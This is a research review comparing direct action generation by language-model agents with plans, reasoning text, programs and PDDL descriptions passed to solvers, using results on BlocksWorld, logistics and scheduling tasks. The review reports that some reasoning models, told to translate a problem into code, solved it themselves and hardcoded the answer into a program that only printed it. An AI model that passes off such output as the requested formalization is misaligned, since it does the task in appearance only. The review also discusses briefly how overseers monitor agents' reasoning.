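# Do Readable Intermediate Representations Make Language-Model Agents More Accurate Than Direct Generation?

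## What is being compared

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, chooses actions that affect something outside the model, such as a file, a web page or a robot arm. The model can output those actions immediately, or it can first write an *intermediate representation* from which the actions follow. An intermediate representation is anything the model writes between receiving a task and issuing actions that a person or another program can inspect, such as a plan, a piece of code, a formal description of the task or a page of reasoning. In *direct generation*, the model produces the action sequence without an outside solver. People disagree about whether intermediate representations make agents succeed more often and make things up less.

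Much of the interest in such structure comes from oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a second language model to monitor the agent by reading its actions, its reasoning text, or both. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists four places to look: the model's reasoning text, its internal activations, its external actions, and the messages that agents send each other.

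Advocates of explicit structure think an agent can be made readable without becoming less accurate, though overseers might accept some loss of accuracy in return for readability. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, had language models list the entities, state variables, actions and constraints of a problem before planning. They report that the plans were easier to interpret and broke fewer constraints, and they attribute hallucination to reasoning without a clearly defined model of the problem. Their evidence is thin, since they graded selected examples by hand on scales such as low, medium and high. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, survey about 80 works and favour having the language model build a formal description and conventional software do the planning. They too cite both reliability and explainability as reasons.

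### The vocabulary, on one delivery

Most of the controlled evidence comes from planning tasks and simulated robots, where a program can check whether each action was possible. The terms come from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, and a small delivery example is enough to explain them.

A truck is in Dijon. Package 1 is in Lyon, package 2 is in Dijon, and both must get to Paris. Roads connect Lyon to Dijon and Dijon to Paris, but no road runs directly from Lyon to Paris. The truck has room for both packages.

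A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the locations of the truck and the two packages. An *action*, here driving, loading or unloading, changes one state into another. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it is possible. For example, loading package 1 in Lyon requires both the truck and the package to be there. The *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet. A *solver* is a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal. *Chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. *Hallucination* is output that asserts or uses something unsupported by the task, the environment or a tool result, such as a road from Lyon to Paris, though individual studies often use a narrower definition.

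"Agent" is less precisely defined than the other terms in the question. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reserves the word for systems that sense or change an environment while they act, and treats a model that writes its entire plan in advance as a separate case. Many other authors don't separate the two, and much of the evidence about "agents" concerns plans that a model wrote before any action was taken.

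### Four pipelines

**Actions only.** The model reads the task and outputs this:

```
drive dijon lyon
load p1 lyon
drive lyon dijon
load p2 dijon
drive dijon paris
unload p1 paris
unload p2 paris
```

A plan needs at least seven actions. The typical error is a step whose preconditions don't hold, such as `drive lyon paris` straight after the first loading. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models and six prompting methods on whole plans, and 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was impossible when it came up.

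**Reasoning text, then actions.** The same list now follows a paragraph of prose:

```
p2 is already in Dijon, but p1 is in Lyon. Fetch p1 first,
come back through Dijon for p2, then take both to Paris.
```

Here the list may not match the prose. If the model leaves out `load p2 dijon`, the truck reaches Paris without package 2 and the last unloading is impossible, but a person who read only the paragraph would have approved the plan. Kumar and Rana write that chain-of-thought plans often skip intermediate states and leave assumptions unstated.

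**A program that a computer runs.** The model writes code, and the code issues the actions:

```
for p in packages:
    go_to(start[p])
    load(p)
    go_to(goal[p])
    unload(p)
```

The function `go_to` looks up a route and issues one `drive` for each road. This program delivers the packages one at a time and needs nine actions, two more than necessary. Errors tend to occur in the loops. For example, if the code that sets the starting places contains `start[p] = cities[i+1]` instead of `cities[i]`, it puts package 1 in Dijon, and the first `load` fails. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in a small sample of faulty programs from the model Qwen2.5-Coder. In a transport task, half the errors were in loops that assign packages to places or capacities to trucks. The programs in that study generated a formal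 description for a solver, which then chose the actions, so this pipeline is not sharply distinct from the next.

**A PDDL description for a solver.** PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for planning tasks. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file holds the general rules: the kinds of fact that can be true or false, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file holds the particular case: the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. One action and most of the problem file for the delivery look like this:

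```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (truck-at ?from)) (truck-at ?to)))

(:init (truck-at dijon) (package-at p1 lyon) (package-at p2 dijon)
       (road lyon dijon) (road dijon lyon)
       (road dijon paris) (road paris dijon))
(:goal (and (package-at p1 paris) (package-at p2 paris)))
```

A PDDL description does not fix an order of events. Tantakoun and colleagues write that PDDL specifies what to achieve and leaves the solver to work out how, while a Python program spells out the steps. A language model in this role is called a *formalizer* because it translates the task, and the solver computes the actions.

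The typical error is a wrong fact or a wrong goal. If the formalizer adds `(road lyon paris)`, the solver returns a six-action plan that uses a road that doesn't exist. If it omits package 2 from the goal, the solver returns a five-action plan that leaves package 2 in Dijon. Jiang and colleagues found extra starting facts in 64% of the problem files that the same Qwen model wrote for large block-stacking tasks, and missing goals in 57%.

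| Pipeline | What it exposes | Who or what can read it | What computes the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The action list | A person; a plan checker | The language model |
| Reasoning text, then actions | Prose and the action list | A person; a second language model as monitor | The language model |
| Program | Source code | A programmer; the interpreter that runs it | The running program |
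| PDDL and solver | Objects, rules, starting facts, goal | A person who knows PDDL; syntax checkers; the solver | The solver |

### Degrees of "direct"

The first two pipelines are both direct generation because neither uses a solver. But reasoning text is also an intermediate representation, so a study that compares "structure" with "direct" generation may be comparing two kinds of intermediate representation. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model could write out its reasoning in the direct condition.

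An instruction to skip the reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will answer directly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ended their prompt with a request to "Provide only the plan for the given instance" and a short checklist. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model trained in long reasoning, still wrote reasoning before its answer, so its output doesn't really count as "actions only", even though the final answer contains only actions. On some tasks where random strings replaced the meaningful names, it used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

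Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead chose models without built-in reasoning, because reasoning models already do internally part of what the tested prompting methods are meant to draw out. Their direct condition, a single call for the plan, is therefore much closer to the first pipeline. Jiang and colleagues group two reasoning models and one ordinary model under one heading, all producing plans directly.

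A model can also reason without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. A model that outputs only a list of seven actions may still have done a fair amount of computation that nobody can read.

### Readable, checkable, used

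Arguments for intermediate representations tend to run three properties together, and a representation can have any one of them without the others.

A representation is *readable* if a person can follow it and would notice a mistake in it. Formal representations are not always readable. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a single sentence describing 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered blocks in one stack. In PDDL, that sentence becomes tens of thousands of lines, which no overseer will read, but a programmer might properly review a short program that generates those lines.

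A representation is *checkable* if a program can test it. Software can confirm that a PDDL file obeys the grammar, that a solver finds a plan for it, and that the plan follows from the file. The file with the imaginary road passes all of these tests, because they don't check whether the file is a *faithful translation*, a description that contains exactly what the task contains. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a solver's guarantees hold only relative to the description it is given. Tantakoun and colleagues likewise conclude that current systems can produce PDDL that parses and can be solved, but that it remains uncertain whether it matches what people wanted.

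The representation is *used* if the actions depend on it causally, so that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the actions. A solver nearly guarantees this, because its only input is the file, not the original request. The guarantee is incomplete because real systems have additional steps. Laule and colleagues pass the solver's plan to another language model, which rewrites it in their simulator's action format and could in principle alter the plan.

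Prose reasoning has no such mechanism. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that a model's rationale need not reflect the computation behind its answer, so they measure only the plans and actions. Kumar and Rana's method falls in between. They prompt the language model to plan using only the problem description it has just written, but nothing outside the model enforces this. That description, a list of entities and constraints, would control the actions much more strictly if a solver read it.

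### How studies count success

A success rate is the share of tasks in which the system reached the goal under a study's own rules, and these rules differ between studies. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan *executable* if every action is possible when its turn comes, *valid* if it also ends in a goal state, and *optimal* if it is a valid plan of the shortest possible length. The nine-action delivery from the Python loop is valid but not optimal, so it would pass only where a study doesn't require the shortest plan. The researchers also report a graded score, the shortest possible length divided by the actual length, on which this plan would get 7/9, or about 0.78.

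The choice of accuracy measure can change a result a lot. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for plans directly, 45% of its answers on solvable tasks were executable, but only 25% reached the goal. Checking only for impossible actions would have nearly doubled the model's measured accuracy.

Corrêa and colleagues give each model one attempt, count any valid plan as a success, and check validity with VAL, a standard plan checker. They leave out optimal planning as a harder problem on which conventional solvers still have a decisive advantage. Laule and colleagues run the final plan in a simulator that the system couldn't access while writing its PDDL. The plan passes only if every action can be executed and the goal holds at the end. A plan that uses the imaginary road fails because the road doesn't exist in the simulator.

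On very large tasks, the solver often crashed or ran out of time, so Jiang and colleagues compared the formalizer's problem file with a reference file and counted an exact match as a success. They acknowledge that this may understate accuracy. In the delivery example, a file with the unnecessary goal `(truck-at paris)` would fail their test, even though the truck ends up in Paris anyway and the seven-action plan is unaffected. Conversely, a perfect file counts as a success even if the solver never delivers a plan.

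The studies also differ in how many attempts they allow and what material they give the model. In Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, the formalizer had three attempts to write PDDL with correct syntax, although both it and the direct approach had one chance to plan. Jiang and colleagues supply the domain file and ask only for the problem file. Laule and colleagues withhold the preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them from a loose description in English. Corrêa and colleagues give their models the complete PDDL as input, so the models that "plan directly" in that study start from a formal description somebody else wrote. A score of 70% in one of these studies and 80% in another wouldn't show which pipeline is better, because both pipelines would have to be tested on the same tasks, with the same information and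 under the same rules.

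## The case for a formal description solved by a program

People who favour formalizers argue that language models are good at translating between languages but bad at searching through long chains of possible actions, while conventional solvers search well but can't take English as input. They conclude that the language model should describe the problem and a solver should work out what to do about it. Most later work starts from the version of this argument in *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). *LLM+P* treats PDDL as just another language, so that describing a planning problem in it becomes a "machine translation" task. It also compares the solver to a calculator, since a language model that can use a calculator doesn't need to be trained on every possible sum.

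Their opening example comes from BlocksWorld, a classic test problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. GPT-4 had to plan how to turn a single stack of five blocks into two stacks. The fourth of its six moves put block b2 on b5, which was invalid because b3 was already on b5. A solver, working from a PDDL file that GPT-4 had written, produced a correct plan that differed only in putting b2 on the table.

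### From LLM+P to complete descriptions

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4, which had no built-in reasoning, on seven kinds of task from planning competitions, with 20 tasks of each kind. The formalizer produced a valid plan for 69% of the tasks on average, compared with 17% when GPT-4 wrote the plans directly with one worked example in the prompt. Tree of Thoughts, a search method in which GPT-4 proposes and rates partial plans, did worse than asking for a plan directly, mostly because it ran out of time. The researchers also had a real home robot put away a mustard bottle and throw out a soup can. The formalizer's plan dealt with the can on the way to the pantry and had a travel cost of 22, while the direct plan went back for the can and had a travel cost of 31.

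The formalizer had help from a domain file written by a human expert and a prompt containing a sample problem with its PDDL. Without that sample, it solved nothing in any of the seven domains. On the five-block problem, for example, it invented a fact, `(empty)`, and omitted that b1 was on the table. Even with the sample, it failed every task in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles. Liu and colleagues trace most failures to faulty problem files. In Floortile, the files left out which tiles were connected, so no valid plan existed.

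Later researchers took these aids away one at a time. Laule and colleagues describe NL2PDDL, which rebuilds the domain file action by action, and NL2Plan, which writes both files from a minimal text and then makes one repair pass. Huang and Zhang (2024) ran the broadest early test in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, asking models to write the entire PDDL description with no sample. They also varied the English, from "heavily templated" wording that spells out every precondition and effect almost as PDDL does to "natural" wording that leaves out what a person would take for granted. They counted a plan as correct if the checker VAL accepted it against the true PDDL, which the models never saw.

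| Tasks solved out of 100 (formalizer / direct) | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, natural wording | 60 / 33 | 68 / 87 | 81 / 91 |
| BlocksWorld, heavily templated | 89 / 29 | 94 / 96 | 84 / 86 |
| BlocksWorld with nonsense names | 70 / 0 | 95 / 74 | 54 / 21 |
| Logistics, natural wording | 2 / 1 | 7 / 14 | 9 / 12 |
| Logistics, heavily templated | 13 / 0 | 47 / 21 | 64 / 22 |
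| Barman, heavily templated | 0 / 3 | 0 / 19 | 2 / 22 |

GPT-4o, an ordinary model, does clearly better as a formalizer in nearly every case. The other two models write long reasoning before they answer in both conditions, and their results are mixed. Both do better answering directly on the version of BlocksWorld worded as people would describe it. But a third reasoning model, o1-preview, does better there as a formalizer, scoring 91 against 82 directly, so the results don't divide neatly between ordinary and reasoning models.

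The row with nonsense names is the best evidence for the translation argument. In that version, blocks "crave" each other and the arm can "attack" or "feast". GPT-4o produced no correct plans directly, but it translated 70 of the 100 problems well enough for the solver. The names make no difference to a solver, and a translator can copy them without knowing what they mean.

The same table also shows how much the formalizer's success depends on easy translation. The nonsense-name problems use the heavily templated wording, and the formalizer's large advantage in Logistics, a task of moving packages by truck and aeroplane, disappears when the wording is natural. In Huang and Zhang's example from BlocksWorld, a person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on it, so the natural text omits the fact that the block is "clear". Models often leave that fact out of the PDDL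 too, and the solver then finds no plan or a wrong one. In a sample of 20 of GPT-4o's failures on natural BlocksWorld, 18 had errors in the problem file and only 2 in the domain file. In natural Logistics, all 20 had errors in the domain file.

Results on Barman, a cocktail-mixing task with 12 actions and 13 kinds of fact, show the value of supplying a domain file. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 that file and a sample, its translations led to valid plans for all 20 of their Barman tasks. The stronger models in Huang and Zhang's test had to write everything themselves, including the domain file, and had almost no success. The tasks and prompts also differed, but the domain file very likely explains most of the difference in results.

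*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the language model's job further. The model fills in a form listing objects, relations, and starting and goal conditions, and an ordinary script, rather than the model, turns the form into a PDDL problem file. If the solver fails, a larger model reads the error messages and repairs the file. On eight competition domains, with the domain file supplied, this system solved 97.5% of tasks, compared with 71.9% for LLM+P and 11.9% for direct generation, both using GPT-4o. Without the repair step, it solved 83.8% using a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

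Hua and colleagues also tested household tasks with incomplete descriptions, on which LLM+P scored 20.0% overall and direct generation scored 27.2%. The whole difference comes from table-setting, where LLM+P scored 4.0% and direct generation 38.7%. LLM+P was slightly ahead at assembling a computer, and both methods scored zero on cleaning and on setting up an office. On these tasks, translating the description and solving it with a program beat direct generation overall only in their own system, which uses a restricted translator and a repair loop and scored 83.5%.

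*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a formalizer outperformed proprietary models that generated actions directly, on three domains. The formalizer had extra training and could use the solver's messages to repair its files. The paper warns that the result compares two whole pipelines and doesn't isolate the quality of the translation, a caution that applies to most of the evidence for this approach. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), which trains a model on a solver's verdicts, reports that formalizers still omit meaning, struggle with natural wording, and fail on large formal structures. The last weakness is surprising, because formalizers should have their greatest advantage on large problems.

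### The size argument

Jiang and colleagues compare searching with translating by counting facts and states. If a problem has *n* objects and its longest facts mention *r* objects each, the number of possible facts grows in proportion to *n*^*r*, which is polynomial in *n*. A state is a choice of which facts are true, so *F* possible facts allow up to 2^*F* states, a number that grows exponentially with *F*. A formalizer has to pick out the right facts, but a model that generates actions directly must, on their account, also find a path through the states. Letting that model reason for longer gives it more attempts at the search but does not make the search smaller.

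BlocksWorld has five kinds of fact. A block can be clear, on the table, in the robot's hand or on another block, and the hand can be empty. For *n* blocks that makes *n*² + 3*n* + 1 facts, counting the impossible ones in which a block sits on itself. Most combinations of facts are also impossible, since a block can't be in two places, so the number of real arrangements is a fairer measure than 2^*F*. An arrangement divides the blocks into stacks and orders each stack. The figures in the last row come from the method in Massey's *Compute the number of states for an n-block Blocks World planning problem* (2024).

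| | 5 blocks | 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to write for the start, if all blocks are in one stack | 7 | 32 |
| Possible facts | 41 | 991 |
| Possible actions | 50 | 1,800 |
| Combinations of facts | about 2 × 10¹² | about 2 × 10²⁹⁸ |
| Real arrangements, with the hand empty | 501 | about 2 × 10³⁵ |

Going from 5 blocks to 30 multiplies the number of possible facts by about 24 and the number of arrangements by about 4 × 10³². The number of candidate plans also grows. The solver's plan for Liu and colleagues' five blocks has 12 actions, a lift and a release for each of six moves, and 50 possible actions allow about 2 × 10²⁰ sequences of that length.

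These numbers are correct, but they don't show how hard the search is. Anyone can solve a BlocksWorld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes no search and at most two moves per block, so at most 60 moves for 30 blocks. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux analyse methods that produce nearly shortest plans in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second on 1990s computers. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and the program for this on their web page *Blocks World* handles up to about 150 blocks.

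So if a language model fails at 30 blocks in a test that accepts any valid plan, the 2 × 10³⁵ arrangements can't be the whole explanation. More likely, it loses track of where the blocks are, as GPT-4 did with b5, but over a much longer list of moves. If so, the formalizer still has an advantage, but for a different reason. It has to get only the first and last situations right, while direct generation also has to get every situation in between right.

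One of Jiang and colleagues' own results fits this reading. In OpenStacks, a task about processing customer orders, their two reasoning models produced nearly perfect plans directly, even for large problems. They followed a crude recipe: open enough stacks for every order, start all the orders, then ship them all. A huge search space does no harm when such a recipe exists and the model follows it.

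### BlocksWorld-XXL

To test the argument, Jiang and colleagues built BlocksWorld-XXL, a set of 200 problems with 5 to 100 blocks each. They used two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For direct generation, they prompted the model to reason through the objects, actions and goals before giving its plan.

All three models scored 20% or lower by 30 blocks when they generated plans directly, and the reasoning models had shown some ability only at 5 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% through 100 blocks. Qwen stayed above 70% until 80 blocks, then dropped to 30% at 100 blocks.

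Qwen declined because it had trouble with long texts. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with a method they call divide-and-conquer. The model first writes the header of the problem file, including the list of objects. It then receives the description one sentence at a time and writes one line of PDDL for each, and a program joins the lines. Each sentence in these problems states a separate fact, so the model never has to remember what it wrote earlier. This brought Qwen from 30% back to 100% at 100 blocks, without any change to the model. Direct generation can't be split up as simply, because whether an action is possible depends on all the actions before it.

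This is the most striking evidence for formalizers, but the test favoured them, partly because Jiang and colleagues supplied the domain file. The direct condition received it too, but only as more text to read, while the formalizer was spared half of its writing. When Huang and Zhang withheld the domain file, so that models had to write it themselves, every model failed on Barman.

The scoring also helped the formalizer pipeline. On large problems where the solver timed out, a matching problem file counted as a correct plan, while direct generation had to produce an actual plan. Jiang and colleagues justify this by correctly pointing out that every BlocksWorld problem has a solution, but nobody showed that the solver could find one at the sizes where the pipeline's lead is most impressive. A specialised BlocksWorld program could have found one, but the appeal of PDDL is that one general solver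 is supposed to work for every task.

The published prompts were also uneven, since the formalizer's prompt includes reminders specific to BlocksWorld, such as that each block must rest on exactly one thing, while the prompt for direct plans is general. None of this is likely to explain a gap between 20% and 100%. But it does make the experiment better evidence of how well models transcribe a long, orderly list of facts than of how well complete agents perform. The 30-block limit for direct generation is also not fixed, since Corrêa and colleagues found frontier models that rival conventional solvers.

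### When one sentence stands for thousands of facts

The descriptions in BlocksWorld-XXL go through the blocks one by one, even when there are 100, stating what each is on and whether it is clear. Each clause becomes a line of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues think this makes formalizers look better than they are, because people don't describe large problems that way. They call a problem *unraveling* if a short description translates into a much longer formal one.

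In their transport task, a single sentence states that every location has a direct road to every other, in both directions. That makes 90 road facts for 10 locations and 9,900 for 100, though the sentence stays the same length. Another clause gives every road the length 1, which doubles the count. Translating sentence by sentence doesn't help here, because one sentence accounts for nearly all the facts.

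An ordinary formalizer has to write out each of those facts. Jiang and colleagues observed that its output grew with the size of the problem but became shorter at the largest transport size, because the model left out a large part of the starting facts.

Their remedy is to have the model write a program that prints the PDDL, an arrangement they call a *higher-order formalizer*. The road network needs four lines of Python:

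```
for a in range(1, 101):
    for b in range(1, 101):
        if a != b:
            print(f"(road location-{a} location-{b})")
```

For a thousand locations, only the two upper limits change. The solver still receives the full list of facts, but the language model doesn't have to write it.

Length is only part of the difficulty. One of their unraveling BlocksWorld problems has 100 blocks in two stacks, with odd numbers in one and even numbers in the other. Its starting position needs just 103 facts, fewer than a typical 100-block problem in BlocksWorld-XXL, where the blocks stand in many more stacks. Yet the ordinary formalizer became unreliable on this task too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writing out the facts requires a language model to track a changing state, as if running a program, and that this is harder for it than writing the program. Direct generation probably fails for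 a similar reason. When the formalizer has to work out a description instead of copying it, it must do some of the state tracking it was supposed to avoid.

The benchmark has 280 problems in four domains, with ten problems at each size. Direct generation scored close to zero, except with the two reasoning models on OpenStacks. In BlocksWorld and transport, the ordinary formalizer's scores fluctuated or declined, and the program-writing version beat it. In OpenStacks and ChildSnack (making sandwiches and taking them on trays to groups of children), the ordinary formalizer continued to score well with the two reasoning models, and the program-writing version only matched it.

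Jiang and colleagues enlarged those two tasks to check whether they were just too small to be hard for the ordinary formalizer. With 300 children in ChildSnack, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of the problem files right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%. With 300 orders in OpenStacks, they got 90% and 100%. At 1,000 children or orders, the only completion the paper reports is DeepSeek-V4-Flash on OpenStacks, at 70%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary formalizer probably scales on these tasks. However, the number of facts in ChildSnack grows only in proportion to the number of children. Going by the sample problem, 300 children need about 1,700 starting facts, less than a tenth of what the transport task needs at 100 locations. A formalizer can pass the 300-children test and still fail on a task in which every object relates to every other.

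Two details of the set-up weaken the case for programs a little. The published BlocksWorld prompt contains a sample program that already builds one stack of odd-numbered blocks and one of even-numbered blocks, the same arrangement as in the sample problem. A model could copy it and then transcribe the goal, so the transport result is probably better evidence. The program-writing pipeline also prompts the model a second time to review the repeating patterns in its own code. This review raised the scores of Qwen, the weaker model, in all four domains, so some of Qwen's improvement may come from the review.

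Programs also have their own kinds of errors. In one ChildSnack problem, Qwen's code divided the children into equal groups starting with child 1, but the correct grouping started with child 2, so the code misplaced a child at every boundary between groups. However, the mistake was confined to a single line of code.

### Timetables and puzzles

The size argument should apply well beyond moving blocks. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tests the approach on scheduling calendars, planning trips, arranging meetings and solving logic-grid puzzles. The answer to such a problem is a set of values that satisfies all the stated rules. With *n* unknowns and *d* possible values for each, the description grows roughly as *n* + *d*, while the possible answers number up to *d*^*n*. Li Zhang co-wrote this paper,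 Huang and Zhang's study, and the work on higher-order formalizers, so the group had no obvious reason to want the approach to fail.

Formalizing the problem did worse than direct generation in 15 of 24 pairings of a model with a dataset. An answer counted as correct if it satisfied every constraint. The models could reason before answering directly, and four of the six were reasoning models. When formalizing, the models wrote code, in Python or for a constraint solver, and could revise it up to five times if it crashed or found no answer. Their accuracy still fell steeply as problems grew. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest.

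Most of the errors in meaning were simple misreadings, such as mistaking the start of a time slot for its end. Because the code still ran and returned a schedule, nothing triggered a revision, even though the schedule broke the real rules. A short description still gives the model many chances to get a detail wrong.

Amonkar and colleagues also read a sample of the reasoning that two of the models wrote while they were supposed to be translating. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning samples, and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's, were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself by listing options and backtracking. Sometimes it then wrote its own answer into the program, with no constraints and no search, so running the code only printed that answer. The researchers suspect that this comes from training, which rewards reasoning models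 for reaching solutions and gives them little practice at describing a problem without solving it.

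## The case for plans and reasoning written in plain language

A solver needs a complete formal description of the task, and few websites or office jobs come with one. Many researchers therefore leave out the solver and have the language model write notes in plain language, such as a plan or a list of constraints, which it reads back when it chooses its actions.

Writing plans and reasoning in plain language could help because a language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. For example, a model that has just written that a truck is in Lyon with package 1 on board can look that up, whereas a model that has written only a list of actions has to work out the truck's position again from the whole list.

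ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the agent keep track of a changing situation in writing. The agent writes a short passage of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result, and repeats. In the delivery example, it might drive to Lyon, then write that package 1 is in Lyon, package 2 is still in Dijon, and the road to Paris goes through Dijon anyway. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues quote the original claim that such passages "help the model induce, track, and update action plans".

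In Plan-and-Solve (Wang et al., 2023), the model writes down its subgoals before filling in the individual actions. Here, the subgoals are to collect package 1, collect package 2 and take both to Paris. Writing them down first is meant to keep the model from driving through Dijon without collecting package 2.

Model-first reasoning, the method of Kumar and Rana, puts the rules of the problem into the notes as well. The first of its two prompts forbids a solution, so the model has to finish describing the problem before it plans. For the delivery, the description might look like this:

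```
Entities: truck, package 1, package 2, Lyon, Dijon, Paris
State: where the truck is; where each package is
Actions: drive (needs a road between the two cities)
         load (needs truck and package in the same city)
         unload (needs the package on the truck)
Constraints: no direct road between Lyon and Paris;
             the truck holds two packages
```

### The argument for describing the problem first

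Kumar and Rana think that many failures blamed on bad reasoning come from a bad or missing description of the problem. Even logical reasoning gives a wrong answer if it starts from a description that omits a constraint. On their account, chain of thought improves a model's reasoning but not its description of the problem. The model mentions facts about the state only when it happens to need them, and a long passage can contradict itself. They see the same weakness in ReAct, where the record of the state is scattered over a growing transcript. Engineers define their variables before they calculate, and PDDL users have to do the same. Kumar and Rana want that discipline without the formal language, the solver or any extra training.

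To test the idea, they compared model-first prompts with chain of thought and ReAct on tasks such as scheduling medication, planning routes, allocating resources and solving logic puzzles. They name ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of the systems they used, but give no versions. They graded the results by hand, rating model-first prompts "Low" for constraint violations, "Rare" for unstated assumptions and "High" for clarity. ReAct got "Medium-Low", "Occasional" and "Medium", and chain of thought got "Medium", "Frequent" and "Low". They don't report success rates or the number of tasks.

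These results show that chatbots can write such a description on request and that the plan that follows looks better in some cases, but not how often that happens. Kumar and Rana chose the examples themselves and graded a method they had invented, apparently knowing which method had produced which plan. The clarity grade hardly counts as a finding, because a plan that comes with a list of entities and constraints will always look more structured than one without. The comparison with ReAct also looks unfair, because they criticise it for assuming observations when it apparently had no real environment to supply any. In their abstract, they cite ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) as confirmation that the separate description matters, but the paper contains no results from them.

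Kumar and Rana acknowledge that an error in the description carries over into the plan. Their hypothesis is plausible, but it needs a test in which a program counts the failures.

### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran a test of that kind, though not of model-first reasoning itself. They wrote 50 tasks in English, and a checker judged every action against PDDL descriptions that the models never saw. Three of the five domains are classics: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with two grippers, and moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two, assigning internet traffic to servers and moving hospital patients between beds, are new, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Ten of the tasks are impossible, and the shortest plans for the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions.

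In the offline half of the study, the model wrote a whole plan in advance. The researchers compared asking for the plan directly with five other prompting methods. Two were chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve, described above. *Step-Back* has the model first write 6 to 12 constraints and general facts about the problem. *Self-Refine* has it criticise and revise its own draft, here only for mechanical faults such as unknown names. The fifth, Tree of Thoughts, searches through partial plans and was also tested by Liu and colleagues.

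In the online half, the model acted one step at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The basic method was ReAct. *Reflexion* added written lessons after malformed commands, and *Critic* used a second call to the same model to approve or reject each proposed action. Across four models, there were 1,200 offline and 600 online attempts.

| Solvable tasks solved, % | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average tokens per attempt |
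|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 1,500 |
| Chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 7,100 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 32,300 |
| ReAct (online) | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 25,600 |
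| Reflexion (online) | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 28,700 |
| Critic (online) | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 45,100 |

Chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve raised the success rates of three models by up to 20 points and slightly lowered that of Flash-Lite. The two offline methods that used the most tokens, Self-Refine and Tree of Thoughts, used about 5 and 22 times as many as a direct request and gained little or nothing. Success rates varied more between models (17% to 61%, averaged over prompts) than between prompts (28% to 48%, averaged over models).

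None of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers made 20 comparisons with the direct request, enough that about one should look significant by luck. Their correction therefore required the strongest result to have a probability below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, of arising by chance. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed directly and failed one that it had solved, which gives a probability of about 0.02. With only 40 tasks, the smallest improvement that could pass was 25 points, from ten gains and no losses.

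So the failure to pass is weak evidence against these prompts. Averaged over the four models, chain of thought raised success from 35% to 47.5%, and Plan-and-Solve raised it to 45%. A real gain of about ten points seems more likely to me than no gain, though the prompts use two to three times as many tokens.

 Each method had only one run per task, however, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

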